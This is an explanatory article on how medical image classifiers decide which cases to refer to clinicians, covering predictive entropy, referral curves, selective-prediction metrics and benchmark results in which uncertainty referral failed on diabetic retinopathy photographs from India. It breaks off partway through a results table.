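# Referral failures in medical image classifiers: when a model sends on too few or too many cases at a new hospital

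## How a medical image classifier decides which cases to refer

A medical image classifier is a program that estimates the probability that a patient has a certain disease from an image, such as a retinal photograph or a chest X-ray. Developers train a neural network to do this on images that clinicians have labelled. Clinics mostly use classifiers to sort patients. The program handles some cases alone and refers the others to a clinician. Developers usually set the referral rule using images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, known as the home site. At a new site the cameras and patients are different, and the same rule can refer far too many cases or too few. Researchers call any such difference between the two sites' data domain shift.

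Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is the longest-running use of medical image classifiers for referral. The disease can cause blindness but has no symptoms at first, so people with diabetes need regular checks, and many places have too few eye specialists to do them. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in medicine to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Its manufacturer has reported that over 1,000 clinics have deployed it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

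### From image to probability

A digital image is a grid of numbers. The network's layers turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers that describe the image's content, and a last layer weighs these and adds them up into a score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) used RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images, to turn each photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,024 numbers, and trained only the small last layer on top.

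The raw score is the logit, the log-odds of disease. It can take any value, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit.

A logit of zero means a 50% probability of disease. Positive logits mean a higher probability, and negative logits mean a lower one. A chest X-ray model that checks for several conditions produces a logit for each.

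A classifier also needs a definition of "disease". Clinicians grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) through mild, moderate and severe to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced form). *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) notes that international guidelines set the threshold for referral to an ophthalmologist at moderate (grade 2). Most retinal classifiers therefore separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, which are called "referable" retinopathy.

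### Positive referral: the model suspects disease

In positive referral, the classifier refers a patient for examination when the disease score passes a set value, called the operating threshold. IDx-DR works this way. It recommends either referral to an eye care professional or rescreening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a referral rule flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the rule clears. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites and could analyse 819 participants. The system flagged 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the remaining 621, a specificity of 89.5%, and flagged 65 who did not need a referral.

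Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the criterion of patient safety, since a missed patient may go untreated. A needless referral harms the patient less, because an eye specialist will examine them before any treatment, but it burdens the clinic. *Beyond the Model* (2026) points out that high sensitivity in mass screening produces hundreds or thousands of false-positive referrals. These patients compete for appointments with people who have the disease.

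Lowering the operating threshold reduces missed cases but increases unnecessary referrals, and raising it does the opposite. Mardhani tested an ordinary classifier on 1,878 photographs from the public DDR dataset, 844 of which showed referable disease. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed 188 diseased cases and wrongly flagged 199 others. At 0.03, it missed none but flagged 928 of the 1,034 photographs without referable disease, so a clinic using that threshold would examine nearly everybody.

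The usual summary of performance over all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores. If a new camera added the same amount to every logit, the AUROC would not change, but the number of patients above a fixed threshold could double.

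Such a change would spoil the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues show the size of the effect in *Calibration* (2019), using a cardiology example that doesn't involve images. Two British models for ten-year cardiovascular risk had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the first was well calibrated and the second overestimated risk. With the same 20% threshold for intervention, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206.

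### Uncertainty referral: the model is unsure

With only a disease threshold, the model classifies every image, including those with a logit close to zero. With uncertainty referral, the system sends those images to a clinician instead of classifying them. This is also called abstention, deferral or selective prediction. The cases the model still classifies itself are the retained cases, and their share of all cases is the coverage. If 20% of images go to a clinician because of uncertainty, coverage is 80%.

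The rule needs a number for "unsure", and the common choice is predictive entropy. For a disease that is either present or absent, with probability p, it is

H(p) = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is highest when both answers are equally likely and falls towards zero as the probability nears either end.

| Probability of disease | Logit | Predictive entropy (nats) |
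|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 2.2 (or −2.2) | 0.325 |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 4.6 (or −4.6) | 0.056 |

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same entropy, so entropy does not show whether the model favours a positive or a negative result. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, express this in terms of logits. Any entropy cut-off corresponds to a band of logits centred on zero, and images inside the band go to a clinician. With a cut-off of 0.325 nats, the band runs from −2.2 to 2.2. Images above the band are referred as positive, and images below it are not referred. The overall referral rate is the share of all cases that reach a clinician, whether as uncertain or as positive.

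The referral band stays centred on a probability of one half even when the operating threshold is elsewhere. Suppose a clinic sets the threshold at 0.03 for high sensitivity. A patient at 0.029 is then cleared and a patient at 0.031 is flagged, yet both predictions have an entropy of about 0.14 nats, which counts as confident under most rules.

Referring uncertain cases to a clinician can catch missed disease with fewer false alarms than lowering the disease threshold. On 366 photographs from APTOS, an Indian retinal dataset, Mardhani's best model missed three diseased cases and raised 30 false alarms. Lowering its threshold to 0.20 eliminated the misses but increased the false alarms to 67. Sending the 73 most uncertain photographs to a clinician also left no missed cases among the retained photographs, where specificity was 91%. However, this comparison rests on only three missed cases,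 and the results for the retained photographs don't include any mistakes the clinician makes on the other 73.

A referral rule that sends on too many images saves little work, because clinicians still have to read most of them. If it refers too few, or the wrong ones, the model's mistakes go out without a clinician checking the images. Band and colleagues single out false negatives with low uncertainty as particularly dangerous, because the model clears a diseased patient and no expert sees the image.

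Rejecting a photograph for poor quality is different from being uncertain about the diagnosis. IDx-DR has a separate algorithm for image quality, and in the trial it returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 of 852 participants. Other products have no such output and classify every image they receive.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed rate

A clinic can set an uncertainty rule in two ways, and domain shift harms each differently. Under a fixed uncertainty threshold, the clinic refers every image whose entropy exceeds a value chosen in advance, usually on home-site data. The workload then depends on where the new site's logits fall. For example, if the threshold refers images with logits between −2.2 and 2.2, a new camera that adds 2 to every logit can cause two kinds of error. A healthy image that would have scored −3 at home now scores −1, so a clinician has to read it. Another healthy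 image that would have scored 0.5 and gone to a clinician now scores 2.5, so the model confidently reports disease without referring it.

The same is true of disease thresholds, and a difference in patients alone can change the share of cases a model flags. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) reports on a retinal product used at a hospital in Lodi, Italy. The manufacturer sets the product's operating threshold, and users cannot change it. The product flagged 23.8% of patients with type 2 diabetes and 51.9% of those with type 1, who were much younger on average.

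Under a fixed referral rate, the clinic decides what share of images its staff can read, say 20%, and refers that share, starting with the most uncertain. Domain shift then changes which cases the model keeps, but not the workload from uncertainty referral. The rule refers a fifth of the images whether the model is wrong about one in fifty or about half of them, and it helps only if the errors are among the most uncertain cases. When Mardhani tested the APTOS model on DDR without retraining it, the model missed 616 of the 844 diseased cases. Referring the most uncertain 20% still left 519 missed cases among those the model kept. A fixed rate also requires a batch of cases to rank, but patients arrive one at a time, so a clinic would have to turn the rate into a cut-off using its own recent images.

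### What differs between sites

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the differences by their source. Acquisition shift comes from the scanner, its resolution and contrast, or the imaging protocol. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a retinal AI system that its maker has paired with a handheld camera. The camera takes one image per eye instead of two, and its images have less contrast and show a smaller area of retina than the desktop model's. Population shift comes from the patients' age, sex, ethnicity or habits. Young retinas, for example, often have bright reflections, which Abràmoff and colleagues say a system can mistake for deposits caused by disease. In manifestation shift, the same disease looks different in the body. Much of the literature on referral groups changes in the images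 together as covariate shift.

Prevalence shift, a change in how common the disease is, can be very large. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports malignancy in 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University, where the model originated, 27 of 103 from Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, prevalence affects the share of referred patients who have the disease. With 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a clinic that screens 1,000 people, 240 of whom have the disease, will refer about 285, about 209 of whom have it. If only 24 have the disease, the clinic will refer about 119, about 21 of whom have it. The Lodi clinic was close to the second case. Referable retinopathy was present in 2.4% of its patients and in 25 of the 271 the product flagged. Prevalence shift also disrupts calibration.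 Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model from a setting where the disease is common may overestimate risk where it is less common.

Labelling rules also vary, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. The IDx-DR trial counted swelling of the central retina as disease and used a second kind of scan to find it. In Lodi, one ophthalmologist graded the same photographs the software had processed and did not grade this swelling separately. The same patient could therefore count as a missed case in one study and a correct negative in the other. Adjusting the images will not fix this, and somebody may have to relabel them.

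Real sites differ in several ways at once. EyePACS, an American collection of retinal photographs, and APTOS, an Indian one, differ in cameras, image quality, ethnicity, patients' other illnesses and severity of disease. About 19% of EyePACS images show moderate or worse retinopathy, against 41% in APTOS, and the most advanced grade makes up 2.2% of EyePACS and 8.1% of APTOS. When a referral rule works on one collection but fails on the other, the failure alone does not show which difference caused it.

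### How uncertainty referral began in retinal screening

Leibig, Allken and colleagues brought uncertainty-based referral to retinal screening in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017). They wanted to copy the way a junior doctor asks a senior colleague about a hard case. They trained a network on the EyePACS photographs, released through a public Kaggle competition, and measured its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They ran each image through the network 100 times, switching off a random part of it each time, and took the spread of the 100 probabilities. Then they referred the images with the widest spread and scored the network on the rest, an early form of the referral curve.

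Referral improved performance on data from the model's original source. When the most uncertain 20% of images were referred, accuracy at detecting any retinopathy rose from about 87% to at least 90% on the rest. For moderate or worse disease, the AUROC rose from 0.927 with no referral to 0.938, 0.947 and 0.956 with 10%, 20% and 30% of images referred. The choice of images also made clinical sense. At one setting, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients whose two eyes had conflicting labels, compared with about 8% of the retained images.

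The entropy of a single ordinary run did much worse. For mild disease, referring up to about 30% of images by that measure was worse than referring them at random, and Leibig and colleagues concluded that the repeated runs were necessary. Later results were more favorable to single-run entropy. Band and colleagues found that referring half the images raised an ordinary network's AUROC from 0.874 to 0.911 on images from the same source as its training data, though dropout still did better, going from 0.914 to 0.953.

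Leibig and colleagues also tested their networks on Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 retinal photographs. Referring 30% of cases again improved the networks' score, from 0.955 to 0.978. They took this as evidence of robustness to a change of dataset, though the change was small. The networks scored higher and were less uncertain on Messidor than on the original dataset, and a separate test for unusual images found the two sets similar.

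In a harder test in the same paper, the researchers fed the networks about 49,000 everyday photographs with no retina in them. Uncertainty was higher on average for these than for the home retinal images, but the values overlapped too much to tell the two groups apart reliably. Their explanation was that this kind of uncertainty is high where the line between healthy and diseased could plausibly run, and an image can be quite unlike anything in the training data yet lie far from that line.

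## How to test referral at a new site: the referral curve

A model can be confident about images it classifies badly, so a hospital should test uncertainty referral on its own images before relying on it. The usual test is the referral curve, which plots the model's performance on the retained cases against the share of cases referred for uncertainty. The curve rises if most errors are among the uncertain cases, but stays flat or falls if the model makes many of its errors with high confidence.

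### Building the curve

The test needs images from the new site and a reliable diagnosis for each. Band and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues follow the same basic procedure:

1. Run the model on every image and record the probability of disease.
2. Compute the predictive entropy of each prediction and sort the cases by it.
3. Measure performance on all the cases, as accuracy or AUROC. This gives the point at a referral rate of zero.
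4. Remove the most uncertain 1% of cases and measure performance on the rest.
5. Remove another 1%, measure again, and continue until few cases remain.
6. Average the heights of all the points. This is the referral-curve area.

The model's score excludes the removed cases. For example, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does not count images sent to a radiologist as correctly classified.

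Cases can also be ranked by their highest class probability, which gives the same order as entropy when there are two classes. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical image collections, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat the plain probability. They used test images from the same source as the training images, so the result may not hold at a new site. If many cases have the same score, their order in the file can affect the curve. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by averaging the result over random orderings of the tied cases.

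The procedure ranks the new site's cases against each other, so it doesn't test an entropy cut-off from the home site. A hospital that plans to use such a cut-off should also calculate the share of its own images that exceed it and mark that referral rate on the curve.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 labelled cases and the model gets 140 wrong. The 300 most confident predictions include 45 errors, the next 300 include 15, and the 400 least confident include 80.

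| Referral rate | Retained cases | Errors among them | Accuracy | Errors left by random referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 140 | 86% | 140 |
| 40% | 600 | 60 | 90% | 84 |
| 70% | 300 | 45 | 85% | 42 |

Referring the 400 least confident cases sends clinicians 80 of the 140 errors and raises accuracy on the rest to 90%. Referring the next 300 adds 75% to the clinicians' workload but catches only 15 more errors. Accuracy on the remaining cases falls because the model had classified nearly all of those 300 correctly. At a 70% referral rate, the entropy ranking does slightly worse than picking cases at random. A hospital with enough staff to read 700 images would do better to refer the 400 least confident cases and a random 300 of the others, which would leave 30 errors on average instead of 45.

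Band and colleagues describe two ways to choose a referral rate from the curve. A hospital with a target, such as 95% accuracy, can find the lowest rate that reaches it. A hospital whose specialists can read at most 20% of images can look up the performance at that rate. If the curve rises all the way, the best rate is the highest one the staff can manage. In the example it doesn't, and 40% is better than 70%. A hospital that picks the peak of a curve should check that rate on new cases, since part of the peak may be due to chance.

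*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a related curve that divides the gain in accuracy from referral by the largest gain possible. In the example, that gives 4/14, or 29%, at a 40% referral rate and −7% at 70%. On images from different clinics and scanners, one of the paper's methods became less accurate as it rejected more cases.

### Why accuracy and AUROC can disagree

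Referral changes the mix of diseased and healthy cases that a model retains, which affects accuracy and AUROC differently. Suppose a model retains 280 diseased cases and 20 healthy ones. It gives the same high score to all 280 diseased cases and 12 of the healthy ones, and a low score to the other 8. The model is right about 288 of the 300 cases, so its accuracy is 96%.

AUROC compares every diseased case with every healthy one, which makes 280 × 20 = 5,600 pairs. The diseased case has the higher score in 2,240 pairs, and the scores are equal in the other 3,360. By the usual convention a tie counts as half, so

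AUROC = (2,240 + 1,680) / 5,600 = 0.70.

The formula in Srivastava and colleagues' paper gives no credit for ties, and would make it 0.40.

Accuracy is high here because 93% of the retained cases are diseased, so a program that reported disease every time would be right just as often. AUROC gives the 20 healthy cases as much weight as the 280 diseased ones, so it shows the failure to recognise healthy patients. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does the same. Here it is the average of 100% and 40%, which is also 70%.

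AUROC can also fall when little is wrong. One of Band and colleagues' models, a combination of three networks, had an accuracy of 89.3% on home-site images with no referral, 96.9% with half the images referred and 97.6% with 70% referred. Its AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.885 and then rose to 0.916. They explain that at high referral rates a model starts to refer cases it classifies confidently and correctly, which lowers the AUROC of the rest. A small dip in AUROC is therefore weak evidence of failure if accuracy keeps rising. A steep fall, like the one both groups found with photographs from India, is much more serious. It helps to plot both measures and label each point with the number of diseased and healthy cases.

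### One number for the whole curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number to compare models. The referral-curve area is the curve's average height. The risk-coverage area is the average error rate among the retained cases over all levels of coverage. The two areas add up to one if the referral curve shows accuracy and both cover the same range, but they have no such relationship if it shows AUROC. Both are abbreviated AURC, although higher is better for the referral-curve area and lower is better for the risk-coverage area.

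A third measure, the excess area, compares the model with a perfect ordering, in which every error is more uncertain than every correct prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the best possible accuracy at each coverage c for a model whose accuracy with no referral is a:

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a.

The model in the example makes 860 correct predictions, so with a perfect ordering it would reach 100% accuracy after referring 14% of cases. Its real curve is 10 percentage points below this bound at a 40% referral rate and 15 points below at 70%. The excess area is the average of this gap over all coverages. Real models are unlikely to reach the bound because some images are ambiguous. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources.

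The newest of these measures is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a replacement for the risk-coverage area. At each referral rate, the curve shows retained errors as a share of all cases, including referred ones. In the example, these shares are 14%, 6% and 4.5%. AUGRC averages this share over all coverages, so it measures how often an error gets past referral.

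The table gives each measure for the 1,000 cases, assuming that errors are spread evenly within each of the three groups.

| Measure | Better when | Example | Random order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral-curve area (accuracy) | higher | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.990 |
| Risk-coverage area | lower | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| Excess area | lower | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.010 |

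All four areas make the model look slightly better than random, and none shows that its curve turns down after 40% referral. A referral-curve area of 0.870 is higher than the accuracy with no referral, which could be mistaken for a sign that referral works. The areas are useful for comparing models, but a hospital needs to see the curve.

The areas under the referral and risk-coverage curves also depend on both how often the model is wrong and how well it ranks its errors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a model with a high error rate has a high risk-coverage area even if its ranking is perfect. A worse area at a new site may therefore only mean that the cases there are harder.

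The excess area was meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but Traub and colleagues point to several studies in which it did not. A random ordering is equally useless whatever the model's accuracy, yet its excess area is 0.130 for a model with 86% accuracy and 0.049 for one with 95%. *When should we trust the annotation?* divides the excess area by the value for a random ordering, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The model in the example scores 0.92.

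Traub and colleagues mainly object that the risk-coverage area gives too much weight to confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) worked out the weights in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. An error has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the case's confidence rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case has a weight of about 7.5, and an error in the middle has a weight of about 0.7. AUGRC makes the weight proportional to the rank, so the most confident error counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The 45 most confident errors in the example are 32% of all errors, but they account for 76% of the risk-coverage area and 61% of AUGRC.

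This weighting can reverse a comparison between methods. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, Traub and colleagues found that a method with lower accuracy and a worse ordering scored better on risk-coverage area. The better method made 446 errors, a few of them with very high confidence, and those few raised its area sharply. The images in question were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

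The extra weight on confident errors comes from coverages of a few percent, where a model would keep too few cases to save much work. It therefore may not suit even a hospital that wants these errors to count heavily because no clinician will see them. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over part of the range when some referral rates are irrelevant.

AUGRC has limits of its own. It depends only on the accuracy a and on the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random error, here called q:

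AUGRC = (1 − q) a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

In the example q is 0.56, barely better than guessing. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that two uncertainty scores for the same classifier have the same a, so AUGRC and q always rank them the same way. Reporting both AUGRC and q does not give two independent pieces of evidence. The curve behind AUGRC never rises as more cases are referred, since referral can only remove errors from the count. A hospital that looked only at that curve would see 14%, 6% and 4.5%, and could miss that the last step was worse than random.

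None of these measures distinguishes between missed disease and false alarms. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that a measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers cannot distinguish serious errors from minor ones. The table in the example would be the same whether the 45 confident errors were all missed disease or all false alarms. A hospital should therefore count the two kinds of error separately at each referral rate.

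Published areas are also hard to compare when papers compute them differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a result on language models but could not determine whether the original area covered the whole curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage. A perfect ordering would have scored about 0.01 over the shorter range, but the original paper reported 0.068. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling predictions from five separately calibrated test rounds can give a noticeably different area from averaging the five areas.

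### Small samples at high referral rates

At a 95% referral rate, only 50 of 1,000 test cases remain, so one more error lowers accuracy by two percentage points. AUROC is also undefined once the retained cases are all diseased or all healthy, because it needs both diseased and healthy cases to pair. Srivastava and colleagues stop at 95% for this reason and average the 96 points from 0% to 95%. A site with little disease may have to stop earlier. At the Lodi clinic's prevalence of 2.4%, 1,000 patients would include 24 with referable retinopathy, and the 100 most confident cases might include none. Researchers should compare two models over the same range of referral rates.

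In the first example, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at a 70% referral rate runs from about 81% to 89%, so the test cannot show that accuracy there is lower than the 86% with no referral. It does show that accuracy falls as the referral rate rises above 40%. The most confident group of 300 cases has 45 errors and the next 300 have 15, a difference of 10 percentage points with an interval of about 5 to 15. Comparing separate groups is easier than comparing points on the curve, because neighbouring points share most of their cases.

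Bootstrapping gives an interval for the whole curve. The hospital draws a random sample of its test patients with replacement, rebuilds the curve, and repeats this several hundred times. It should sample patients rather than images, because a patient's two eyes tend to be alike. Band et al. and Srivastava et al. instead report the variation over six training runs, which shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on which patients were in the test.

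The area under the risk-coverage curve is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual estimate is biased in small samples, and that its error shrinks at a rate of √(ln n / n) as the number of cases n grows. They tested this on everyday images and product reviews, and left domain shift and rare classes to future work.

### Testing positive referral

Positive referral needs a separate test, because a referral curve does not show how many patients the system will flag. AUROC ignores the operating threshold, and accuracy is usually computed at a probability of 0.5. The hospital should lock the threshold at the value it will use in practice, run the model on consecutive patients, and report the sensitivity, the specificity and the alert rate, which is the share of all patients the model flags. The three are related:

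alert rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

The alert rate determines the workload but is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the model flags 300, an alert rate of 30%. At that same rate, the model could have found 90 of the diseased patients and raised 210 false alarms, or found only 30 and raised 270.

A good ROC curve also doesn't show that a model's locked threshold will work at a new site. Band and colleagues compare their models with the British National Health Service's minimum for automated retinopathy screening, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If a model's ROC curve passes above that point, some threshold meets the standard, but it may not be the locked one. A new camera can shift every logit by the same amount without changing the ROC curve.

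A hospital can measure the alert rate from the first day because it requires no diagnoses. Measuring sensitivity requires diagnoses for the patients the model cleared as well as those it flagged, since the missed cases are among the cleared patients. It also requires enough diseased patients for a precise estimate. If a model finds 22 of 24, its sensitivity is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 98%. Adding diseased patients from the hospital's archive would narrow the interval, but the hospital should leave them out when it calculates the alert rate.

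## When sorting by uncertainty fails: retinal photographs from India and adult chest X-rays from a second hospital

In 2021, Band and colleagues trained neural networks on American retinal photographs and tested them on photographs from India. The networks ranked the Indian patients well. But when the researchers removed the cases with the most uncertain predictions, most of the networks did worse on the remaining cases than on the full set. The experiment was part of the RETINA benchmark, a public set of tests for uncertainty referral. Other groups have since found similar failures with other networks and with chest X-rays.

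### How the benchmark works

Band and colleagues used 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, the American collection, to train models to detect referable retinopathy (grade 2 or higher). They tested the models on another 42,670 EyePACS photographs for the home site and 2,929 photographs from APTOS, the Indian collection, for the new site. The Indian photographs are noisier, with blur, dim backgrounds and artefacts around the edge of the retina. The researchers rescaled every retina to the same size, smoothed the images and trimmed the rim, which removes some of the differences between cameras.

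All the networks had the same design, a common 50-layer image network called ResNet-50, but they estimated uncertainty in different ways. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its internal weights. A Bayesian network has a range of plausible values instead. It classifies each image several times with different draws from that range (five, in this benchmark) and averages the probabilities. The entropy of the average has two parts:

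entropy of the average probability = average entropy of the draws + disagreement between the draws.

Suppose two draws from a Bayesian neural network give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same image. Each has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, but their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The other 0.637 nats come from the disagreement between the draws. Bayesian neural networks should therefore be less confident about unfamiliar images, as long as the draws disagree about them. If every draw gives the same wrong answer with high probability, the entropy stays low.

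The benchmark tested six ways of training a network, each as a single network and as an average of three, for a total of 12 methods. The six included the ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout. Mean-field variational inference learns an average value and a spread for each weight separately, and a "radial" version draws the weights differently. The rank-1 method limits the random variation to a small set of factors that rescale the weights. Function-space variational inference works with the network's outputs instead of its weights. Band and colleagues tuned every method on home-site images only.

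### Results on the Indian photographs

When no cases were referred, all 12 methods had a higher AUROC in India than at home, although their accuracy was slightly lower. Nearly all met the British minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian photographs, while only the dropout networks met it at home. Band and colleagues found that the larger share of diseased patients in India did not explain the higher AUROC. They suggest that differences in the patients or cameras might.

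The table shows the AUROC for eight of the methods as the referral rate rises.

| Method | Home, no referral | Home, 70% referred | India, no referral | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
| Three ordinary networks | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
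| Three dropout networks | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.868 | 0.623 |
| Function-space inference | 0.885 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| Three rank-1 networks | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.924 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Three mean-field networks | 0.854 | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.942 |

Referring 70% of cases improved all 12 methods on images from the same source as the training data, but made 10 of them worse on the images from India. After referral there, the ordinary network ranked patients little better than chance.

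The network's accuracy hardly changed, from 86.2% with no referral to 87.6% at a 50% referral rate and 85.4% at 70%. An AUROC of 0.554 and an accuracy of 85.4% can occur together only if most of the retained cases belong to one class. The network made about 404 errors on the 2,929 photographs. If specialists read the 2,050 most uncertain photographs, about 128 errors would remain among the other 879, compared with about 121 if the 2,050 were picked at random.

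A hospital that chose the method with the best referral curve at its home site would have picked one that failed in India. The three dropout networks had the highest AUROC at home at every referral rate in the table, but their AUROC fell to 0.623 in India. The mean-field networks were among the weakest at home, yet their referral curves were the most reliable in India. With half the cases referred, the three mean-field networks raised their accuracy there from 87.0% to 93.7%.

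Band and colleagues also tested whether high entropy could identify the Indian photographs as unfamiliar. For the ordinary network, a random Indian photograph had higher entropy than a random American one only 38% of the time, so the network was usually more confident about the Indian photographs. The three methods with the highest percentages, 49% to 52%, were also the three whose AUROC in India rose when half the cases were referred. Even with these methods, entropy did not distinguish the two collections, so a clinic could not have relied on a rise in uncertainty to detect the change.

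Even the best method made some very confident mistakes. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, so it penalises confident errors heavily. For the three mean-field networks in India, log loss was 0.72 with no referral but averaged 1.22 over the whole referral curve. Referral removed most of their errors, but the networks were extremely confident in the few that remained.

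A small number of local images helped. In a further experiment, Band and colleagues used 733 labelled Indian photographs, together with home-site images, to choose each method's settings, but did not train on the Indian photographs. The accuracy curves on the Indian test photographs moved upwards and became steeper over the first half of the referral range.

Referral also worked under a different kind of shift. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers trained networks on American photographs with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on severe and proliferative cases. The ordinary network detected 74% of these cases with no referral. Among the retained cases, it detected 93% when half were referred and 99% when 70% were referred. Monte Carlo dropout rose from 86% to nearly 100%, while the radial networks stayed below 65%. The test photographs came from the same collection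 as the training images. They all showed disease, so the test could not measure false alarms.

### The same test in four countries

The failure in India could have been specific to Band and colleagues' networks. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network and nine Bayesian or combined versions on EyePACS, then tested all ten on photographs from four countries. The Finnish photographs came from a hospital district's routine work, and the French ones came from Messidor-2, an enlarged version of the collection that Leibig and colleagues had used in 2017. The table gives the range of AUROC across the ten methods.

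| Test photographs | No referral | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|
| United States (home) | 0.948–0.958 | 0.974–0.984 |
| Finland | 0.924–0.944 | 0.951–0.980 |
| France | 0.959–0.974 | 0.990–0.999 |
| India | 0.952–0.961 | 0.823–0.906 |

Referral harmed every method in India but helped every method in Finland and France, so a change of country alone is not enough to make it fail. Mean-field inference had worked in Band and colleagues' test, but it did not prevent the failure in India, where the combined score of three mean-field networks fell from 0.961 to 0.869.

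Jaskari and colleagues then trained the ten methods on the Finnish photographs instead. On the Indian photographs, all ten again had a lower AUROC with half the cases referred than with none. On the American photographs, three did. This suggests that the cause lies partly in the Indian photographs or their labels, not only in EyePACS.

The result also depends on the task. Jaskari and colleagues trained other networks to predict all five grades of retinopathy, and measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa. This score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It penalises each error by the square of the difference between the two grades, so confusing grade 1 with grade 2 lowers the score only slightly. On the Indian photographs, referral by entropy now improved all ten methods trained on EyePACS. The ordinary network's kappa rose from 0.83 to 0.95 with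 half the cases referred. On the Finnish photographs, where referral had worked for the two-class task, its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.48.

One possible reason is that many of the confident errors in India fall on the border between mild and moderate disease. These are complete errors in the two-class task but only small ones under kappa. Kappa also depends on the mix of grades among the retained cases, so it may have risen partly because referral removed the intermediate grades. Jaskari and colleagues warn that differences in grading conventions may account for some of the variation between countries. If graders in India draw the line between mild and moderate disease differently, some of the networks' confident "errors" are disagreements between graders, and better uncertainty estimates would not remove them.

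### How bad was the failure?

Srivastava, Shenoy and Sridharan (2023) called the drops in performance "catastrophic" in a workshop paper, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*. A longer preprint by Srivastava and colleagues from the same year gives figures for a ResNet-50 and two more advanced models.

| Model and test site | AUROC, no referral | AUROC, referral-curve area | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, referral-curve area |
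|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, home | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
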